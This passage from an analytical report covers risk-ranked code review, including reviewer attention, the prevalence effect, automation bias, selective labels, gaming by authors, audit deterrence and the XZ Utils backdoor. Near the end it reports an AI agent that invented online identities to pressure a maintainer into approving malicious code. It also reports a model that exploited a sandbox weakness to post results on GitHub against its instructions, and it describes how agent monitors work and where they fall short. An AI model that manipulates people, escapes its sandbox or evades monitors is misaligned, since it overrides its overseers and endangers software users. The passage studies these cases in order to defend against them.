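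The *p*/*c* order is still the best one when the reviewer's attention declines. If a defect is equally likely to be anywhere in a change, each line contains *p*/*c* expected defects. The reviewer notices most at the start, so the lines with the highest *p*/*c* should come first. This holds whether the decline is steady or uneven, provided *d* depends only on how much the reviewer has already read.

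### Rare defects

Reviewers can miss defects even when they are not tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also decided much faster that a picture contained none. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

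Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

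The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, if anything. But the clinic may also have had more interruptions, and the study's design does not separate the effect of interruptions from the effect of prevalence.

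Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

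The rarity of each type of target matters as well as the overall rate. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* kept the overall rate constant and found that people missed more targets of whichever type was rarer. A general decline in attention cannot explain this difference. If the same happens in code review, a reviewer who finds plenty of style problems could still overlook a rare security flaw.

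*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of these misses to hasty responses that people can correct if they get the chance. Code reviewers can usually return to a file before approving a change, but they need a reason to do so.

### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons for missing defects. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reviewer reports the item if this impression exceeds a criterion. Defective items look more suspicious than clean ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity measures how far apart they are:

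sensitivity = *z*(share of defective items reported) − *z*(share of clean items reported),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

A reviewer with a stricter criterion reports fewer defects and raises fewer false alarms, while one with lower sensitivity finds fewer defects at the same false-alarm rate. Evans and colleagues found some of both.

| Measure | Session (50% with cancer) | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) |
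|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 88% | 70% |
| Normal mammograms reported | 27% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, calculated from these shares | 1.79 | 1.37 |

With the session's sensitivity and the clinic's false-alarm rate, the radiologists would have found about 83% of the cancers. By this calculation, a stricter criterion explains only five percentage points of the 18-point drop. This estimate is uncertain because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

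Readers who stop searching too soon also appear to have lower sensitivity. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of radiologists' misses happen because they never look directly at the area around the cancer. Asking reviewers to report weaker suspicions loosens the criterion, so they find more defects and raise more false alarms, but it doesn't help them find defects in code they skipped.

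### Distrust after false alarms

People who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. Before a fatal train collision in Washington, DC, in 2009, the control system had been producing about 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week. US investigators concluded that this had thoroughly desensitised dispatchers to the alerts.

This concern is the main reason defect prediction researchers measure IFA, and Huang and colleagues support it with two earlier studies. Parnin and Orso (2011) studied programmers who debugged code using a ranked list of suspicious statements, and Kochhar and colleagues (2016) surveyed practitioners about what they expected from such tools. These studies help explain why people abandon a tool, but they don't show that reviewers who keep using it miss more defects.

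A ranking can lose its advantage if reviewers give up on it. In Huang and colleagues' tests on later periods, size sorting had a recall of 66%. If 30% of reviewers gave up before reaching the first defect, its recall would fall to 46%, just below that of CBS+. Nobody has measured how many would give up.

### Relying on the tool's verdict

The opposite problem is automation bias, which is accepting a tool's verdict without enough checking. A reviewer may report a clean item as defective because the tool flagged it, or skim a defective one because the tool did not. A ranking can have the same effect without any flags, because reviewers may take a low position to mean an item is safe.

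Radiologists have long used programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. *The message matters* found that changing a program's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare. The wording or form of a recommendation can therefore influence *d*, even if the image is the same.

Suppose reviewers find 70% of defects without help. With a tool, they find 95% of the defects it marks but only 30% of those it leaves unmarked. If the tool marks 90% of defects, the reviewers find about 89% in total. If it marks half, they find about 63%, which is worse than with no tool. With these numbers, the tool helps only if it marks more than about 62% of defects. A team that tests only the tool's recall would not notice the loss.

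### How ranking changes the prevalence reviewers see

A good ranking makes defects common at the top of the list and rare at the bottom. The detector in the first example flagged 585 changes, including 90 of the 100 defective ones, so about 15% of the flagged changes were defective. About 0.1% of the other 9,415 changes were defective, as low as the rate for the rarest items in the baggage game.

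Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 defects and reviewers then read everything. When they read the flagged and unflagged groups separately, they notice 90% of the defects in the flagged group and 30% in the unflagged group. When the groups are mixed, they notice 70%. Reviewers therefore find 84 defects by reading the groups separately, instead of 70, but they miss seven of the ten that the detector missed, which only a human reviewer could have caught.

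Reviewers may also raise more false alarms at the top of the list. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes the abstract of a study that found more false alarms in a simulated baggage search when 98% of bags contained a target. Few software rankings come close to that prevalence, but reviewers who expect a defect in every item may report harmless code.

When an effort-aware ranking starts with many small, clean items, reviewers may stop expecting defects before they reach the first one.

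### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence on using a risk score to allocate human attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to AI-supported screening, in which a program assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

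ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses that found a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of examinations in the AI group had only one reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

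| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval is below that limit, so AI-supported screening passed. But the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance. The claim in ICT&health's headline about fewer aggressive cancers goes further than the evidence. Gommers and colleagues report lower counts of several types, such as 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group against 89 in the standard group,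 but only as descriptive results.

The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant. The published rates correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the standard group. Most of the increase in the share therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, although the share also increased for invasive cancers.

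MASAI supports giving more human attention to cases with higher risk scores, but it does not test leaving low-risk cases unread, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also can't separate the effect of allocating second readings from the effect of the program's help with detection.

The same reasoning applies to a second reading of code. If two reviewers each notice a fraction *d* of defects and their misses are independent, the second reading has a score of

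*p* × (1 − *d*) × *d*/*c*.

With a *d* of 0.7, reading E a second time yields 0.16 defects per 100 lines, slightly more than reading A for the first time (0.14). The advantage shrinks if both reviewers tend to miss the same defects, as they probably would if the defects are hard to see.

### Remedies

The most direct evidence from software review is for changing the file order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that a new file order led to 23% more comments than alphabetical order in an evaluation with 29 expert reviewers. Reviewers were also more accurate at identifying files that needed attention, with precision up 13% and recall up 8%. The study by Fregnan and colleagues supports putting the riskiest files first, because one of its planted defects was much easier to find when its file came first.

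Shuffling the files only spreads the disadvantage of a late position more evenly. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compares alphabetical and random orders in the IntelliJ IDEA project, but it examines the comments files receive, not the defects reviewers find. When two people review the same change, giving them opposite orders may be more useful. If we use the detection rates for the boundary case and assume that each reviewer misses it independently, at least one of them would find it 75% of the time. If both used the same order, at least one would find it 85% of the time with the file first and 59% with it last, or 72% on average.

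The only evidence for session limits is the Cisco study, which is observational. Breaks plausibly help, but their value depends on how much attention they restore. In the six-change queue, a break before A that brought *d* back to 0.9 would raise the expected number of defects found from 1.66 to 1.80. A team could measure the effect by comparing how many planted defects reviewers find before and after a break.

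Planted defects can also reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like an L. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays and, after each one, told participants whether it had contained a T and where. During that part, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. They also took longer to decide that a display had no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

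Later experiments in the same paper showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Planting simple coding mistakes may therefore do little to help reviewers find subtle security flaws. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier series of experiments, only bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped them find rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

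Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags to train and monitor screeners. Fregnan and colleagues, among other researchers, have planted defects in code to measure reviewers, but measuring reviewers this way does not test planting as a remedy. A team can use planted defects to estimate *d*. If reviewers find 14 of 20, *d* is about 0.7, though with so few defects the true value could plausibly be from 0.48 to 0.85. The team must remove every planted defect before release.

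Becker and colleagues cite one study in which second readers reduced the prevalence effect and another in which they did not. Several other remedies failed in laboratory searches, including forcing people to wait before answering and recording them on video. People also did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker was used to show them which parts of a display they had not looked at. That result is a reason for caution about Rahman and colleagues' proposal to show how much review each file has received.

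Asking a different question worked better, but only partly. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the object that looked most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the object they had picked was really a target. A code reviewer who must name the most suspicious line in every file could likewise pick the right line and then dismiss it.

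Hiding the scores might reduce automation bias, but there is little direct evidence that it does. If the list is still in ranked order, reviewers can guess the scores from the positions. A team could mix in randomly chosen items to make position less informative, or have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Recording a judgement first keeps the tool's help but takes more time, because reviewers may have to revisit items they have already judged.

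## Authors who adapt to the ranking, and the use of random inspection

A team that retrains its detector on its own inspection results can mislead itself even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Reviewers learn for certain whether an item is defective only by inspecting it, and they use the ranking to choose what to inspect. The team therefore collects labels mainly for items that the current model scores as risky.

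### Labels from inspected items only

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. The missing outcomes are those of defendants whom judges considered risky, whereas in inspection they are those of items that the model rated safe.

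Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are defective. Of the 1,000, 200 are configuration changes, and 20 of those are defective, but the model gives configuration changes a very low *p* because its early training data contained no defective ones. The team inspects the 200 top-ranked changes, all of them ordinary code, and finds 60 defects. If it then labels every uninspected change clean, the next model is trained on 200 more configuration changes labeled clean, including the 20 defective ones, and gives such changes an even lower *p*. If the team leaves uninspected changes out of the training data, the next model gets no new data on configuration changes and the error remains. In both cases the team records 60 defects found and none missed, although the true recall is 60%.

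Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the judges who release the most defendants, because these judges leave the fewest outcomes unknown. They then let a model choose which of the released defendants to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare the model's results with that judge's. A software team could do something similar with a reviewer who inspects an unusually large share of the queue, provided it assigns items to reviewers more or less at random. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) also relies on nearly random assignment, using bail judges in New York City. Correcting for the missing outcomes made its predictions more accurate.

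Such comparisons give no information about items that every reviewer skips. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding data that reflects experts' judgement on cases where they consistently agree. This works if reviewers skip configuration changes because they know the changes are safe, but if they skip them because the ranking puts them last, the added data repeats the model's mistake.

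### Labels that arrive late

Software teams also get labels from users, who run into defects that no reviewer looked for. SZZ can trace the repairs back to the changes that caused the defects, but these labels can take months to arrive. *An investigation of online and offline learning models* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2023) calls this delay verification latency and describes a way to train a model despite it. The team sets a waiting period. If someone finds a defect in a change during that period, the change enters the training data as defective. If nobody does, it enters as clean when the period ends. If someone finds a defect later, the model receives the change again with the corrected label.

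A short waiting period causes many defective changes to be labeled clean. If only half of all defects are found within 90 days, a 90-day wait makes a prevalence of 10% look like 5%. Halving every *p* would not change the order by *p*/*c*, but defects in rarely used code probably take longer to appear, so that code would rank too low.

A long waiting period makes the training data old. Cabral and colleagues cite an earlier study of Qt and OpenStack in which models typically lost predictive power after a year. They also criticise many published evaluations for ignoring the delay.

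### What a random sample can show

Random inspection means inspecting items chosen by chance, whatever their ranking score. It corrects the estimate of missed defects because every item has a known chance of selection. In the example, the team leaves 800 changes uninspected, and 40 of them are defective. If it inspects a random 5% of these, or 40 changes, it finds two defects on average. Because the team inspected one in 20 of these changes, each defect it finds counts as 20, so two defects give an estimate of 40 missed defects and a recall of 60%. More generally, a defect in an item inspected with probability *q* counts as 1/*q* defects. The team can use the same weights when it retrains the model.

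An estimate from one month is very noisy. The sample could easily contain zero to five defects, which would put the estimate of missed defects between zero and 100. A year of samples would contain about 24 defects and give a much steadier estimate. If the 40 inspections come out of the existing budget, the team also loses the defects it would have found in the last 40 changes it would have inspected from its ranked list, probably more than two.

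A sample with no defects is informative too. If a share *π* of the items is defective, *n* random items contain no defects with probability (1 − *π*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

*π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

If 300 random items contain no defects, the limit is 0.99%, which can still mean many defects in a large pool. The detector in the report's first example left 9,415 changes unflagged, and 0.99% of those is about 93, slightly more than the 90 defective changes it flagged. A defect-free sample of 300 would therefore be consistent with a detector that finds only half of all defects. To show with the same confidence that the detector finds at least 80%, the team would need a defect-free sample of about 1,200.

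These limits assume that reviewers notice every defect they come across. If they notice only a fraction *d*, the team must divide the limit by *d*, so reviewers who notice half of the defects can only show that prevalence is below about 2%.

### How authors can change what gets inspected

Authors who know about a ranking may respond to it, often harmlessly. For example, developers who learn that small changes get quick reviews may write smaller ones, which are easier to understand. A response is a problem when it changes the score but not the risk. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. If parents fill their attics with unread books, the number no longer predicts much.

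An author who wants to avoid inspection could influence the process at several points:

- The score: an author who knows what raises *p* may be able to change those characteristics without making the item any safer.
- The apparent effort: because the team ranks by *p*/*c*, an item that looks twice as costly to inspect gets half the score.
- The queue: a fixed budget covers half the share of items when twice as many arrive. Machine-written bug reports strained curl's security team in this way without any plan to hide something.
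- The reviewer: urgency or complaints may lead to a hasty approval, even for an item at the top of the list.

### Detectors that expect a response

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured how badly a detector can fail when authors know how it works. The study used a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from the words in a message, and 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. For each spam message, it calculated the alteration that would get the message past the filter at the smallest loss to the sender. It assumed that a sender gained 20 units from a delivered message and, in the simplest test, lost one unit for every added word.

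| What senders could do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add words, at the same cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, with long ones costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once senders could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message. For each message, the adversary-aware filter identifies the original spam messages that a sender would have altered to produce it, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It did as well against added words as the ordinary filter had done on unaltered spam.

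This recovery depends on each side knowing the other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also let the two sides take turns for several rounds, with the filter learning from the latest messages each time. The contest never settled, as senders stopped using words the filter associated with spam, the filter then lost the association, and the words became useful to senders again. A team that retrains its model only on recent items could similarly lose the ability to catch old tricks.

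In Hardt and colleagues' model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may then change an item's characteristics at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 units to the Contestant, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury must anticipate this response and choose a classifier that is accurate about the original items.

If the team uses a single score, it can allow for authors who lower their scores by lowering the cutoff. Suppose authors can lower a score by up to 0.10 before the effort outweighs the benefit, and the team wants to inspect everything with an original score of at least 0.50. It sets the cutoff at 0.40. An item at 0.55 can fall only to 0.45, so the team still inspects it. An item at 0.45 escapes inspection only if its author lowers the score below 0.40. The team therefore also has to inspect items between 0.40 and 0.50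 from honest authors who leave their scores alone, which adds to its workload.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a broad class of cost functions. They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find even a local optimum. A team therefore cannot rely on being able to compute a score that nobody can game. Random inspection does not need such a score, because altering an item does not change its chance of selection.

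### The deterrence condition

Inspection can also discourage deliberate violations before they happen. Let *q* be the probability that the team inspects an item and *d* the probability that the reviewer then notices a violation. An author gains *g* if the violation goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the reviewer catches it. The author's expected payoff is

(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL* = *g* − *qd*(*g* + *L*).

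This is negative, so that the violation does not pay, when

*q* × *d* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, the right-hand side is 10%. The team must inspect more than 10% of items if its reviewers notice every violation, and more than 20% if they notice half. The table gives the rate that *q* must exceed for other losses.

| Loss *L*, for a gain of 1 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.7 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
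| 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | impossible |
| 4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |

The same formula applies to real penalties. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the maximum fee, *g* is 5 and *L* is 100, so catching just under 5% of evaders is enough to make evasion unprofitable on average.

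Deterrence depends on *q* for the author's own item. A strict ranking alone leads reviewers to inspect every item above the cutoff and none below it, so authors who can get their items below the cutoff face only random inspection. If the random inspection rate is 5%, the loss must be more than 19 times the gain to deter them when reviewers notice every violation, and more than 39 times when reviewers notice half.

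*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies how an auditor should divide inspections among targets of different value. One example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason. The auditor chooses how likely each target is to be inspected and how severe the punishment is. The employee knows both and chooses the violation that benefits them most.

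Suppose a team can inspect only one of two changes. An undetected violation would gain its author 4 units in the payment code and 1 in the help pages, and getting caught loses the author 5 in either case. If the team always inspects the payment code, which matters more, the author puts the violation in the help pages and gains 1. If it inspects the payment code 60% of the time and the help pages 40%, either violation loses the author 1.4 units on average, assuming the reviewer misses nothing. Blocki and colleagues show that the best plan generally makes all targets that receive any inspection equally attractive to the attacker.

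In their model, harsh punishment also does harm, for example by creating a climate of fear that makes employees less productive. Reviewers also raise false alarms, so the penalty will sometimes fall on an innocent author. A later paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows several inspectors who can each check only certain targets, and a separate punishment for each target. That model is closer to code review, where few people can judge every part of a system.

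### Keeping to the inspection rate

These calculations assume that the team announces an inspection rate and keeps to it. If the team instead decides each time whether an inspection seems worthwhile, a higher penalty may not reduce violations at all. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and catching a violation saves 20 hours of later work. If reviewers catch every violation, random inspection saves time overall only when more than 5% of items contain one. When violations are rarer than that, reviewers have a reason to stop inspecting, and authors then have a reason to start committing violations again. The equilibrium violation rate is therefore 5%, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty only lowers the inspection rate at which authors are indifferent between complying and committing a violation.

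Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did lead to less inspection, although offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. One remedy is to assign inspections to someone who is rewarded separately for doing them, but that person might collude with the authors.

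The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to a rate. Das and colleagues proved that, in their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits then never make the auditor worse off. They also compared fixed audit probabilities with probabilities the auditor adjusts after seeing what people have submitted. Adjusting them brought no advantage when there were too many people for any one of them to affect the overall pattern. This result supports a simple published rate for a large project, but a small project with a few regular contributors does not meet that condition.

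### When deterrence fails

With no penalty, *L* is 0 and *q* × *d* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. An anonymous contributor who can lose only a free account is close to this case. Deterrence also does little about ordinary defects, which their authors did not intend, or about authors who don't know or care about the penalty.

If authors ignore the risk of being caught, inspection helps only by catching violations. Suppose reviewers notice half of the violations in the work they inspect. An inspection rate just above 20% is then enough to deter an author who would lose nine times as much if caught as they would gain if not. If the author ignores the risk, about 90% of violations still get through at that rate.

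The best-known attack of this kind on an open-source project targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the work. Collin replied that he had long-standing mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan later became a co-maintainer, and two releases in early 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker control some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than expected. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions had put it in their stable versions.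 Many observers believe the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but nobody has proved it publicly.

A risk ranking might well have missed the attack. Many models use the author's experience as an input, and Jia Tan had a record of more than two years of mostly useful work. Part of the malicious code was in the release packages but not in the public repository, so a ranking of code changes would not have included it. The penalty was also small. The person or group behind the name lost an account and two years of effort but has faced no known legal consequences.

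In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent had invented online identities during a cybersecurity test to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Choosing defences

Random inspection is the most broadly useful defence. It gives every item some chance of inspection and provides labels for items that the ranking would leave uninspected. If the share of defective items in the sample rises, that is a warning that the model is out of date or that authors have adapted to it. The team can publish the sampling rate, but it should draw the sample only after authors have submitted their items, and authors should have no part in the draw. The main drawback is that when violations are rare, a small sample will catch very few, and reviewers may stop expecting to find any.

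Large items need separate protection because they rank low by *p*/*c* and authors can influence their length. A team can reserve part of its budget for large items. It can also draw lines at random and inspect the items that contain those lines. In the six-change queue, a random line has a 40% chance of belonging to A, the longest change, and a 1% chance of belonging to F, the shortest. This method favors the large items that rank low, but it requires more inspection. A change chosen this way has 284 lines on average, compared with 167 if every change has the same chance of being chosen.

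Keeping scores secret makes gaming harder for a while. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. Blocki and colleagues hold that an audit, like a good encryption method, should work even when everyone knows how it operates. Secrecy also hurts honest authors, who could otherwise use a high score as a prompt to retest their change before submitting it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general rules and the rate of random inspection, and to keep only the outcome of the draw private until the inspection starts.

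Submission limits keep a flood of items from using up the inspection budget. A cap on the number of items each author can have waiting is simple to apply, but it does little if authors can easily open new accounts, and it can hold back productive contributors. Under a stricter rule, nothing enters the product until someone has inspected it, even if a flood of items causes delays. This rule suits small projects and critical components better than a large project that can inspect only a fifth of its changes.

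However, delays give people a reason to press the reviewer, and the accounts on the XZ Utils mailing list complained about slow progress. A second reviewer whom the author does not choose makes it harder to wear one person down, but a project with a single unpaid maintainer may not have a second reviewer.

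## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents

AI coding tools can lengthen a review queue even when no author is trying to flood it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, which made conditions unusually favourable for adopting them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

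### More code, about the same amount of commented review

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
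| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and attributed only part of this increase, a factor of 1.46, to adopting and using AI tools. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using them.

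The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Pull requests also got longer. The number of changed lines per reviewer grew about 2.4 times, according to a rough calculation from the average number of lines per developer.

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer grew about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This pattern would be expected if each reviewer could inspect only a fixed amount of code, although a reviewer may also read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

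A longer queue can make a ranking look better while more defects escape review. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 250 lines of the six-change queue. In *p*/*c* order, the reviewer reads E, F and C, which contain 0.95 expected defects, and leaves 1.37 unread. If a second, identical set of six changes arrives and the reviewer still has time for only 250 lines, they read both copies of E and F and one of C. They now find 1.30 expected defects but leave 3.34 unread.

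### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence of quality

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly during the study, and the share that developers merged stayed fairly stable, moving from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. If reviewers look less closely, more defects may go unnoticed until users find them, possibly after the study has ended. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company had changed the review that decides what to merge.

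The revert rate also doesn't measure the total number of reverts. If the number of pull requests triples and the rate stays the same, reverts triple too. The rate also misses faulty changes that developers repair without reverting. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers' model estimated an increase of 2.6 times in bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

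The researchers found that in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show which files the fixes changed, and the comparison leaves out defects that surfaced later or that someone else fixed.

AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests, which means that developers seldom use AI to write changes that undo earlier ones. This difference does not measure how often developers revert AI-written code.

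Earlier research on the quality of AI-written code is mixed. He and colleagues cite work that found rising complexity and technical debt, and a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Neither result shows what share of the defects in such code a reviewer notices, which is *d* in the ranking score.

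There is some evidence about *c*. For the same author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, though that time includes waiting. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, reviewers also spent longer on code they believed a language model had written. If AI-written lines do take longer to check, a ranking that counts all lines equally puts AI-written changes too high.

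### Sending changes past human reviewers

Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which made the overall process look faster than it was for changes that people still read carefully. Across all merged pull requests, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers.

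Automatic approval amounts to a cutoff on the ranking, below which nobody reads a change. If an AI reviewer has already checked every change, the *p* in the ranking score should be the probability that a defect remains after that check. Suppose a routine change and a change to payment code each have a 10% chance of a defect, and developers repair whatever the AI reviewer finds. If the AI reviewer catches 60% of defects in routine code but only 20% in payment code, the remaining probabilities are 4% and 8%, so the payment change should rank higher for human review.

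He and colleagues do not report how many defects passed through each route, so their study cannot show whether the routing was safe. They note that evaluation of automated reviewers has only just begun. A company could test its own routing by having human reviewers check a random share of the changes it would otherwise approve automatically, and counting the defects they find.

### From an agent's actions to a human reviewer

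An AI agent carries out a task by running commands and using other software, often for many steps without human input. The item to inspect is the record of what it did. A typical monitoring system works as follows:

1. Software records the agent's messages, commands and their results, and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts.
2. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the record and rates how serious any misbehaviour is.
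3. Depending on the rating, the system logs the case, pauses the agent or alerts a person.
4. The person reads the record and decides what to do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the monitor needs the whole record. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public rules called for submissions on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI paused access after incidents like this one. It concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the sequence as a whole.

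The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. Users already know what they asked for, which saves some effort in review. But they also want the task finished, which could make them too willing to let the agent continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures can estimate what share of such failures the monitor catches, but not how often it raises false alarms during ordinary work. The post does not state how many alerts the monitor raises, what share people review or how many are false. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it is still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

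### Alert volumes in a simulated deployment

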